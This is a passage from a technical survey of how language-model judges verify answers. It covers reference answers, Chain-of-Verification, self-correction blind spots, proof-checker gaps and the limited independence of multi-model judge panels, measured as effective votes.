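The experiment was small, with 12 questions. Three were essays with no official answer, so the comparison rests on the other nine. The stronger models never graded without the official answer, which leaves open how much a more capable judge would have helped. No human marked the answers, so the judges' consistency doesn't show that their marks were right.

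### Questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with human experts. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference solutions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. Human experts marked 1,200 answers from six language models. Five of those models also served as judges, and the researchers separated the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong.

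In one test, the judge had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

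The gap nearly closes when GPT-4o has the expert's answer, so difficulty can't explain most of it, though the questions GPT-4o got wrong were probably harder to judge for other reasons too. The smaller model Phi-4 did no better than chance on the questions it had got wrong, but its kappa rose to 0.75 when it had an expert's answer. The experts had seen the same model solutions when they marked, which may have raised all the figures in the last column somewhat.

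A correct reference answer makes up for much of a judge's lack of independence. It can also make a weak judge better than a strong judge that has no reference. On questions that each model had itself answered incorrectly, Qwen2.5-7B with an expert's answer reached a kappa of 0.63, about twice that of GPT-4o without one.

### When the official answer is wrong or incomplete

Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges references into which people had inserted mistakes. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. With correct references written by GPT-4o, it was 0.61, nearly as high as with the experts', so a designer can let a model write the references if a person checks them. The check is necessary because when the researchers reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench,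 Zheng and colleagues' question set, they found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15.

An incomplete reference answer usually makes a judge too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges compared 624 answers with lists of accepted answers, wrongly rejecting 66 and wrongly accepting only 5. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the same imbalance on legal questions. Human raters considered 72% of GPT-4o's answers correct, and a judge with the official answers accepted about 3% of the wrong ones but rejected 15% of the right ones. Of the answers it accepted, 98.6% were right, a verifier gain of nearly 27 percentage points out of a possible 28.

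A program can do part of this work without a judge. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) first compares most answers with the official one by exact or symbolic matching. For search questions, it uses a judge only if the match fails, because a correct answer may be worded differently.

A judge may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told 13 judges to mark answers against whatever reference they saw. The judges often rejected answers that matched the false reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at marking against the given reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. Reasoning models were better at following the false reference, but larger models were not consistently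 better. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points on every question set.

Ignoring an absurd reference may be sensible, but the more important case in real grading is a correct reference that contradicts the judge's mistaken belief. Lee and colleagues found that when a judge had answered a question wrongly, it marked about as accurately against the correct reference as against its own wrong answer. This suggests that judges may override references mainly on questions where they already know the answer well.

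Official answers are available for tests and training, but rarely for the questions people ask a model. For those questions, a designer can still control whether the verifier sees the draft answer.

### Hiding the draft

Chain-of-Verification, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2023, uses one model for both writing and checking. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps:

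1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the facts in it. If the draft gives the dates of a war, a question might be "When did the war start and end?"
3. It answers those questions without seeing the draft.
4. It compares its new answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

Hiding the draft matters because a language model generates each word based on all the text before it. If the draft contains a wrong date, the model is more likely to repeat that date when answering the checking question. Without the draft, it has to recall the date from what it learned in training.

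The researchers tested several versions of the method on biographies written by Llama 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta. An automatic fact-checker with access to reference texts then estimated the share of facts that were correct.

| Version | Facts judged correct | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft without checking | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Checking with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
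| Each question answered separately, draft hidden | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Draft hidden, plus an explicit comparison with each answer | 71.4% | 12.3 |

The full method cut the average number of wrong facts per biography from 7.3 to 3.5, while removing only about half a correct fact. Hiding the draft added 2.9 points, and the explicit comparison added 7.7. The researchers didn't try the explicit comparison with the draft in view, so we can't tell how much of its benefit depended on hiding the draft. On the harder of two list-writing tasks, hiding the draft raised the share of correct items from 15% to 22%.

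The model also seemed able to answer questions correctly about facts its drafts got wrong. When it was asked to list people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right. When it was asked about those people one at a time, it answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Checking can help even when the same model writes the list and checks it, because recalling where a named person was born is easier than producing the list.

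The wording of the questions can reduce the benefit. When the model wrote yes/no questions that included the claim, 19% of items on the harder list task were correct, compared with 22% when it wrote open questions. A question such as "Was she born in Boston?" repeats the draft's claim, and the researchers saw examples of a model agreeing with such claims whether or not they were true.

### Errors in a model's own text

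If a model must see the text it is checking, a designer can at least present it as someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether this matters by placing identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The error could be as simple as the claim that one plus one is three. Tsui then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer, and defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

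1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model corrects 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. Across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct the mistake but continued without doing so. Tsui traces this to training examples, which usually show polished answers and seldom show someone noticing and correcting a mistake. Reasoning models, whose training includes many such corrections, had little or no blind spot.

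These were mostly planted errors, and many were easy to recognise. When Tsui showed models errors from their own earlier answers as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, in which case presenting the text differently wouldn't help.

A fresh session makes the judge a little more independent, because it removes the conversation that produced the text. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece either in the original conversation or in a new one that contained only the finished text. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that were planted errors. Reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6%, single reviews in the original conversation 27.1%,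 and second reviews in that conversation 21.7%.

The fresh session's advantage was statistically reliable only over the second review. Song originally reported that a fresh session also beat a single review in the same conversation, but withdrew this claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. The fresh session found slightly fewer of the planted errors, 27% compared with 28%, but scored higher because it raised fewer false alarms. The errors were planted afterwards, so the original conversation contained no faulty reasoning that led to them. A fresh session might help more with mistakes that come from a model's own reasoning.

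*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, found that a fresh session also had little effect on which errors the model noticed. The findings of a fresh review and a same-conversation review overlapped by 60%, compared with 52% for two fresh reviews. Replacing one of two fresh reviews with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the share of planted errors found from 42.7% to 56.7%, although GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Hiding the user's original request from the reviewer had no clear effect.

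This fits the small gains from self-checking that Lu and colleagues found, since their models also worked in fresh conversations. A fresh conversation removes the history of an answer, but the verifier still reads the answer and has the same knowledge as the generator.

### One wrong date, checked three ways

Suppose a model writes that the mathematician Ada Lovelace was born in 1816 and died in 1852, aged 36. She was in fact born in December 1815.

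*With the draft in view*, the verifier reads a fluent paragraph whose numbers seem to agree, since 1852 minus 1816 is 36. The true dates also give an age of 36, because she died two weeks before her birthday. A verifier that looks only for contradictions will accept the mistake.

When the draft is hidden, the verifier receives only the question "When was Ada Lovelace born?" If the model learned the correct year in training and the generator wrote 1816 by mistake, the verifier will probably answer 1815, and comparing the two answers will expose the error. If the model learned the wrong year, the verifier will also answer 1816, and the error will go undetected.

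A verifier given a source, such as a reliable biography, has to find the date there and compare it with the date in the draft. This can catch the mistake even if the model has learned the wrong year.

The next table uses invented numbers to show the difference. Of 100 wrong dates, 60 are slips and 40 are false beliefs. The verifier detects a third of the slips with the draft in view, recalls the right date for 90% of those slips with the draft hidden, and can check 90% of all the dates against a source.

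| Check | Slips caught | False beliefs caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft in view | 20 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 20 |
| Draft hidden | 54 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 54 |
| Source | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 90 |

Hiding the draft also causes false alarms. If the verifier misremembers one date in ten, it will dispute about a tenth of the correct dates. A mismatch shows that the draft or the new answer is wrong, but someone still has to find out which.

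### Evidence from outside the model

The usual way to supply a source is retrieval, which means looking up documents and adding them to the verifier's prompt. Retrieval helps most with facts that a model is unlikely to have learned. In the biography test, Chain-of-Verification did better overall than the search-based system PerplexityAI, but PerplexityAI did better on the rarest subjects. Retrieval can also make up for an incomplete official answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judges that saw only incomplete references gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave average scores between 0.65 and 0.78. A retrieved document can still be wrong or concern a different person with the same name, and the generator may have learned its mistake from the same document.

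A verifier can check a computer program by running it, but the result is only as reliable as the tests. Suppose a user wants to count the days of a hotel booking, including both the first and the last, and the model writes a program that leaves out the last day. If the same model writes the tests, they may contain the same wrong count, and the program will pass. Tests from the user, or known results from an older program, would avoid this.

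*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang et al., 2026) adapts this idea to research-level mathematics, where often nobody has an official answer. The researchers put a proposed solution in a model's prompt as a worked example, then ask the model to solve related problems with known answers. The solution's score is the share of those problems the model gets right. A correct solution should contain a method that carries over to the related problems, while a wrong one should help less or mislead the model.

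One of their problems comes down to counting certain subsets, called left cells, of an algebraic structure. The right answer is 11,504. One wrong solution reduces the problem correctly but then counts a different kind of object and gets 170. A judge might miss this one error. The related problem asks for the same count in another structure, and a model that copies the wrong step will get an answer that doesn't match the known one.

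Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 problems written by mathematics faculty, using sets in which about half the solutions were correct. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, read and scored the solutions as an ordinary judge, its top choice was correct 67.2% of the time. When it used the related problems, that rose to 76.3%. The gain came from the known answers to the related problems, which gave the model information it couldn't get by rereading the solution. Extra computing doesn't explain the gain, because both methods had 64 runs per solution.

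The advantage disappeared on easier problems. On a set of contest questions, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B chose a correct solution 93.5% of the time as an ordinary judge and 85.6% of the time using the related problems. If a model can solve a related problem without help, its success reveals little about the example it was given, and if the problem is too hard, the model fails whichever example it sees. The method also requires suitable problems with reliable answers. The researchers paid mathematicians about $600 for each main problem with its variants and solutions. They had some success with AI-generated problems, but that test relied on models to decide which solutions were correct.

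### What a proof checker leaves open

A formal proof checker provides the strongest form of outside evidence. In a language such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. If the checker works properly, any proof it accepts does establish the formal statement, even if the model that wrote the proof shares its misconceptions with every other model.

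The checker can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose a company wants proof that its software never sells more items than it has in stock. A model writes the requirement as "stock minus orders is at least zero", with both quantities as natural numbers (whole numbers from zero up). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 minus 5 is 0. The statement is therefore true for any stock and orders, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it even if the software sells five items when it has three.

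Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original request. This is much less work than checking the proof, since the statement may take a few lines and the proof thousands. But if a language model does the comparison, it is again judging without an official answer, and it may misread the statement in the same way as the model that wrote it. Hiding the draft can help here too. A verifier that sees only the formal statement can explain in plain language what the statement requires, and a person can compare that explanation with the request. This check will still miss the error if the verifier also misinterprets Lean's subtraction.

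## Nine judges from seven model families voting on the same items

A designer who has no official answer, source or proof checker can still ask several models for a verdict and let the majority decide. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Cohere, made an early case for such panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Most researchers at the time used GPT-4 as the only judge, but the Cohere team replaced it with three smaller models from different companies. Every judge compared answers to factual questions with a reference answer. The table shows how well the verdicts agreed with those of human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

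| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R (Cohere) | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three smaller models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three question sets, and GPT-4 cost seven to eight times as much to run. But Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on all three, and scored either higher than the panel or within 0.014 of it. So most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4 rather than from voting. GPT-4 may have done badly because it second-guessed the reference answers. When the researchers told it not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

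Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found a clearer benefit from combining current models in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. They had ten reasoning models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and compared the ratings with the average rating from 10 to 15 people. Compared with a single judge, combining three different models cut the average bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity when prompts and rating scales could vary, and by 28% and 19% when all three used the same prompt and scale. Adding a fourth or fifth judge reduced bias only a little more.

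Bias here means a judge's tendency to rate too high or too low overall. Some models rate too high and others too low, so averaging their ratings cancels part of the bias, even if the models find the same sentences difficult. The bias was already small, at 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7. A panel that has to accept or reject individual answers also needs members that make their mistakes on different items.

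### Counting effective votes

Kohli measured how far nine judges meet that condition. Two came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is playing a guitar".

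Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. AlphaNLI has a slightly different task, in which the judge picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from their most common label. A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge chooses the better of two chatbot answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

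Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors across the items. On MNLI, the average over the 36 pairs was 0.391. The statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 formula for survey samples converts this average into *effective votes*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation. Suppose each of *k* judges is wrong with probability *p*, and the errors of every pair have correlation *c*. The share of judges who are wrong varies from item to item, with variance

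*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*.

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

If the errors are uncorrelated, *n* equals *k*, and if the judges always err together, *n* is 1. Kohli's panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The next table applies the formula to panels of other sizes with the same average correlation.

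| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

The first five judges provide about 90% of the effective votes that all nine do. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or 2.56, unless their errors are less correlated. Reducing the correlation is far more effective. If it fell to 0.20, the same nine judges would provide 3.5 effective votes.

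The formula for effective votes describes only how much the panel's average verdict varies, so the number of effective votes doesn't translate directly into accuracy. Still, a rough check suggests that the number is about right. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. If we treat each verdict simply as right or wrong, three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 75.2% of the time. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, which is between the results for one judge and three independent judges.

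Asking the same judge several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) drew repeated verdicts from individual models on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Each model's errors correlated across repeats at 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's models. By Kish's formula, five verdicts from one judge would be worth barely more than one independent vote for Qwen3 and about 1.3 for MiniMax.

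Yang and colleagues also tested whether the correlation helps predict a majority vote's accuracy. Their predictions for LLMBar were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed the judges were independent, and by 0.8 points when they included the correlation. They estimated the correlation from the same votes, so the 0.8-point error is somewhat smaller than it would be on new items.

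### The same panel with independent errors

To find out how much the correlation reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel of independent judges with the same strengths and weaknesses as the real ones. Kohli first sorted the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed. For each judge and group, Kohli counted how often the judge gave each label when the right answer was, say, "neutral". The simulation then drew each judge's verdict independently from those frequencies and took the majority. It repeated this 10,000 times for each item.

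| Dataset | Real panel | Simulated independent panel | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the real panel fell 22 points short of the simulated one. On the other datasets the gap was smaller, at 7 to 14 points, partly because more accurate judges leave less room for improvement.

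Some of this gap comes from item difficulty rather than shared misconceptions. The simulation measures difficulty only by human disagreement, so items that confuse models but not people still add to the gap. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the MNLI gap with the three groups and 13.5% with ten. On some datasets it explained up to about a third. A more precise measure of difficulty for models would probably attribute more of the gap to difficulty, but it wouldn't change the panel's accuracy.

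The correlation also makes unanimous verdicts less reliable. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one judge disagreed. A designer could use unanimity to decide which verdicts to send to a person first, but treating the unanimous ones as settled would be risky.

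### Attempts to make the votes more independent

Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 for the two same-family pairs and at 0.39 on average across families. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Two pairs are too few to estimate the effect of family precisely, but Kohli also tried a panel with only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families. It had 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.09 for an average panel of seven, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

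Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the models' output all left the MNLI panel at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. When the judges wrote out step-by-step reasoning before answering, their effective votes fell to 1.94 and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli's explanation is that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors. Reasoning may also have led the models to read the sentences more strictly than the annotators had, which would count as a shared error here. Either way, the result doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps on mathematics problems, where a judge can work out the answer.

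In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They took its 12 most confident mistakes from each of seven sets of human-rated essays, dialogues and answers. Three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek repeated Jev's wrong verdict on these items 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. The human raters had disagreed among themselves on most of these items, so some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable readings. A second decision model gave a similar but weaker result, at 86.5% compared with an expected 48%.

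To make up for the judges' lack of independence, Kohli tried two standard methods of combining their votes. One weights each judge by its accuracy on labelled items. The other, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without labels. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels on any dataset. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

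Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth about 2.2 independent votes, and expects methods that model the dependence between judges to face the same limit. This conclusion is too strong, because Kish's formula describes an equally weighted average, and relying entirely on the best judge is also a weighting scheme. On SNLI, that would have closed 6.5 points of the 14-point gap. The standard methods did worse partly because they give similar weights to judges of similar accuracy, which produces almost the same result as a simple majority.

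### Are the shared errors really errors?

The strength of Kohli's evidence depends on the human labels, and many of the items are ambiguous. All nine judges differed from the most common human label on 51 MNLI items. On 22 of these, fewer than half the annotators had chosen that label. On average, 35% of annotators agreed with the panel's supposedly wrong answers. If several models give an answer that about a third of people also give, their agreement is poor evidence of a common defect.

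Kohli therefore repeated the calculation on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. The panel had 2.67 effective votes on these, up from 2.18 but still far from nine. On RewardBench, which doesn't use the majority labels, it had 1.99. So ambiguous labels can't explain most of the dependence.

Another of Kohli's comparisons gives a rough estimate of how much of the models' error correlation comes from ambiguous items. Ten human labels, drawn at random for each item, were worth 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Random draws for a given item are independent of one another, so the effective number falls below ten only because people agree more on some items than on others. By Kish's formula, these figures correspond to error correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the models. If ambiguity affects models as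 it affects people, it accounts for about a fifth of the models' correlation on MNLI and half on AlphaNLI.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) has models predict which version of a product won a real A/B test, in which different users see different versions, so the votes are checked against outcomes rather than human opinion. Sixteen votes were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.6 independent ones. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kohli's because it is based on the correlation between votes, which includes agreement on correct predictions. But mixing two models or two prompts also made no measurable difference to how well the panel's unanimous predictions matched the outcomes.

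Pooled human labels can also make judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when human raters disagree about code summaries and similar texts, judges compared with a pooled label often seem to match or surpass people.

The formula assumes that all pairs of judges have roughly the same correlation, but the correlations in Kohli's data ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. A second calculation, based on the largest eigenvalue of the full table of correlations, doesn't need that assumption and gave 2.16 effective votes, compared with the formula's 2.18.

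### Can a panel beat its best member?

The best single judge beat Kohli's panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three datasets and was level with it on MNLI. However, a designer needs labelled items to find out which judge is best, and the best judge may change with the task. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three inference datasets. Of these models, xAI's Grok 4.6 agreed least with the human labels on MNLI and most on AlphaNLI.

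Without labels to identify the best judge, it is fairer to compare a panel with an average one, and panels do better by that comparison. Kohli's panel beat its average member by 4.5 points on MNLI. Majority votes by all 32 models beat the average model by 2.4 to 5.3 points, but beat the best model only on SNLI. This largely reconciles Kohli's results with the earlier case for panels, because a vote protects a designer from choosing a bad judge but seldom improves on a good one.

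In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), Donghwan Kim measured how seldom the majority vote of three models is more accurate than the best of the three. Kim formed every possible trio from 20 to 30 models and counted the trios where it was. The models answered questions instead of judging answers, but the arithmetic of voting is the same.

| Question set | Trios that beat their best member | If other questions are used to pick the best member | Average change in accuracy from voting |
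|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 9.95% | 16.15% | −3.7 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 4.68% | 12.81% | −2.7 points |
| MuSiQue (combining facts from documents) | 0.61% | 3.42% | −7.1 points |

The second column of figures is closer to a designer's situation. Kim used half the questions to pick the best judge, then compared that judge with the vote on the other half. The chosen judge was sometimes not the best on the new questions, but it still beat the vote in most cases.

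In every trio, at least one of the other two models correctly answered some question that the best model missed. But voting corrects the best model's mistake only when both others are right, and it overrules the best model's correct answer when both others are wrong. On average, voting overruled a correct answer about three to four times as often as it corrected a mistake.

Some of this would happen even with independent errors. Suppose the best model is right 85% of the time, its two partners are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Voting then corrects the best model on 7.4% of questions (0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7) and wrongly overrules it on 7.7% (0.85 × 0.3 × 0.3). With three models that are each right 80% of the time, voting would instead raise accuracy by 9.6 points. Since Kim tried every combination, many trios must have joined one strong model with two much weaker ones,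 which a sensible designer would avoid. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), an analysis of weighted voting, likewise found that giving models similar weights helps when they are close in accuracy and get different questions right.

There is an exact way to check a proposed trio on labelled items. Let *D* be the share of items on which a pair of models fails together, averaged over the three pairs, and let *F* be the share on which all three fail. The majority is wrong on

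3*D* − 2*F*

of the items. The subtraction is needed because an item that defeats all three models counts once for each pair. If *D* is 10% and *F* is 7%, the majority is wrong on 16% of items, so a member that is wrong on only 15% would do better alone.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found, with newer judges, that the panel did not reliably beat its most accurate member in any condition they tested. They combined verdicts by taking the median, and tried several sets of language models, levels of reasoning effort and ways of presenting the rubric.

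### Thirty-two judges and three ways of counting them

Li and colleagues' panel was more than three times the size of Kohli's and included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. By Kohli's measure, its number of effective votes was no higher, at 1.97 on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

Li and colleagues argue that a single count doesn't account for what the panel is used for. If 60% of people label an item "neutral", 30% "entailment" and 10% "contradiction", Kohli's measure treats the last two labels as equally wrong, but the difference between them would matter to a designer who wants to know how opinion divides. Li and colleagues therefore asked how many human labels, drawn at random for each item, would do as well as the panel at two other tasks.

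| What the panel is compared on | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (effective votes) | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Matching the division of human opinion (human labels) | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of the judges' departures from human opinion (human labels) | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The middle row compares squared errors. On MNLI, the average squared distance between a single random human label and the full distribution of opinion is about 0.454, and averaging *m* labels divides this by *m*. The squared distance for the 32 models' combined distribution was 0.197, so on this measure they were about as accurate as 2.3 human labels (0.454 / 0.197). If the models' average accuracy and correlation stayed the same, an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 2.4 labels.

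The last row is higher because it measures in how many different directions the judges depart from human opinion. Judges can differ a great deal from each other while their average remains far from human opinion. Anyone who reports that a panel is "worth six people" should therefore say what that number measures. The first row is the relevant one for accepting or rejecting answers.

### Replacing redundant judges

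If extra judges add so little, the choice of judges matters more than their number. For six of the nine judges in Kohli's panel, removing that judge alone raised the majority's accuracy on MNLI. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues turned this idea into a selection method. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges, then tried every replacement of one or two of them with other models from the pool of 32. They did this on the three inference datasets and a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. For both panel sizes on all four datasets, some replacement improved both accuracy and variety, measured as in the last row of the table above. In each case, the most varied panel that beat the original on accuracy had 25% to 56% more variety and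 was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

The judges that were replaced ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy, while their replacements ranked between 15th and last. On SNLI, for example, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-max (ranked first and fourth) with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 (ranked 30th and 32nd) raised the seven-judge panel's accuracy from 85.9% to 87.0%. The replaced judges were accurate, but others on the panel already made similar choices. Choosing judges from different companies would not have found these replacements. In random panels of nine, allowing at most one judge per company raised variety by less than 3% on any of the three inference datasets.

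The accuracy gains are much less certain than the gains in variety. With 1,000 items, 0.1 points is a single item. The method also picks the winner from thousands of candidate panels and scores it on the same items, and some of those panels would come out ahead by luck. When Li and colleagues repeated the search on the full inference datasets, with six of the 32 models replaced, the accuracy gains were only 0.03 to 0.26 points, and they again chose and scored the panels on the same items. A designer who uses this method should choose the panel on one set of labelled items and compare it with the best single judge on another.

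## Four models solving the same problem separately

Kohli's nine judges chose from two or three labels, so judges that were wrong about the same item often had to give the same wrong label. A panel can avoid this if its members write their own answers. Each member solves the problem without seeing the generator's answer, and a program compares the results. However, this means that no member can notice a faulty step in the generator's reasoning. The method also works only if the final answers are easy to compare, as numbers are.

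Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested such a panel with four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. In the main test, Qwen wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and the other three models each solved it once. The method kept the candidate whose final answer matched the most answers from the other three models. It broke ties by keeping the answer Qwen had given most often.

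Liu compared the panel with three alternatives that chose from the same 12 candidates. Repeated sampling, also called self-consistency, takes the generator's most common answer. In self-scoring, Qwen rates each of its own solutions from 0 to 10. The third alternative is a reward model trained on labelled examples to score solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each method chose a correct solution, for four of the seven benchmarks.

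| Method | AIME-2024 (30 problems) | AIME-2025 (30) | MATH-500 (500) | GPQA (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-scoring | 30.0 | 33.3 | 93.2 | 26.3 |
| Repeated sampling | 36.7 | 33.3 | 95.2 | 33.3 |
| Best of four trained reward models | 56.7 | 36.7 | 95.6 | 32.3 |
| Panel | 56.7 | 40.0 | 96.6 | 35.9 |
| Best possible choice | 56.7 | 43.3 | 98.6 | 53.0 |

On AIME-2024, at least one candidate was right on 17 of the 30 problems, and the panel chose a right one on all 17. Repeated sampling chose a right answer on 11. Liu reports a p-value of 0.001 for this difference, but a sign test on six wins and no losses gives about 0.016. OlympiadBench provides stronger evidence because it has 674 problems. The panel was right on 72.6% of them and repeated sampling on 65.4%.

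The result was weaker on GPQA's science questions, where the panel led repeated sampling by only five questions. A gap that small could easily be chance. When DeepSeek wrote the candidates instead, the lead grew to 6.6 points and was statistically significant. The panel's advantage over the best trained reward model was within the margin of error on both MATH-500 and GPQA, so the panel's main attraction is that it needs no reward training.

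### Controls for accuracy and panel size

The panel might have won because its members were better at mathematics than Qwen. To test this, Liu compared groups of different models, each answering once, with the same number of answers from a single model. Liu averaged the single-model results over all four models, so that individual answers on both sides were equally accurate on average. On AIME-2024, the mixed groups scored 13.3 points higher with two answers, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points, so only AIME-2024, a set of 30 problems, showed a clear benefit under this control.

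Liu also had the four models answer directly instead of choosing from Qwen's candidates. Their vote scored 70.0% on AIME-2024, while repeated sampling from Qwen reached 43.3% even with 32 samples. This second comparison doesn't control for accuracy, and the models differed widely in ability. Removing Qwen or DeepSeek raised the panel's score to 77%, while removing Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50%. Liu acknowledges that the vote doesn't beat the best member when the members' abilities differ greatly.

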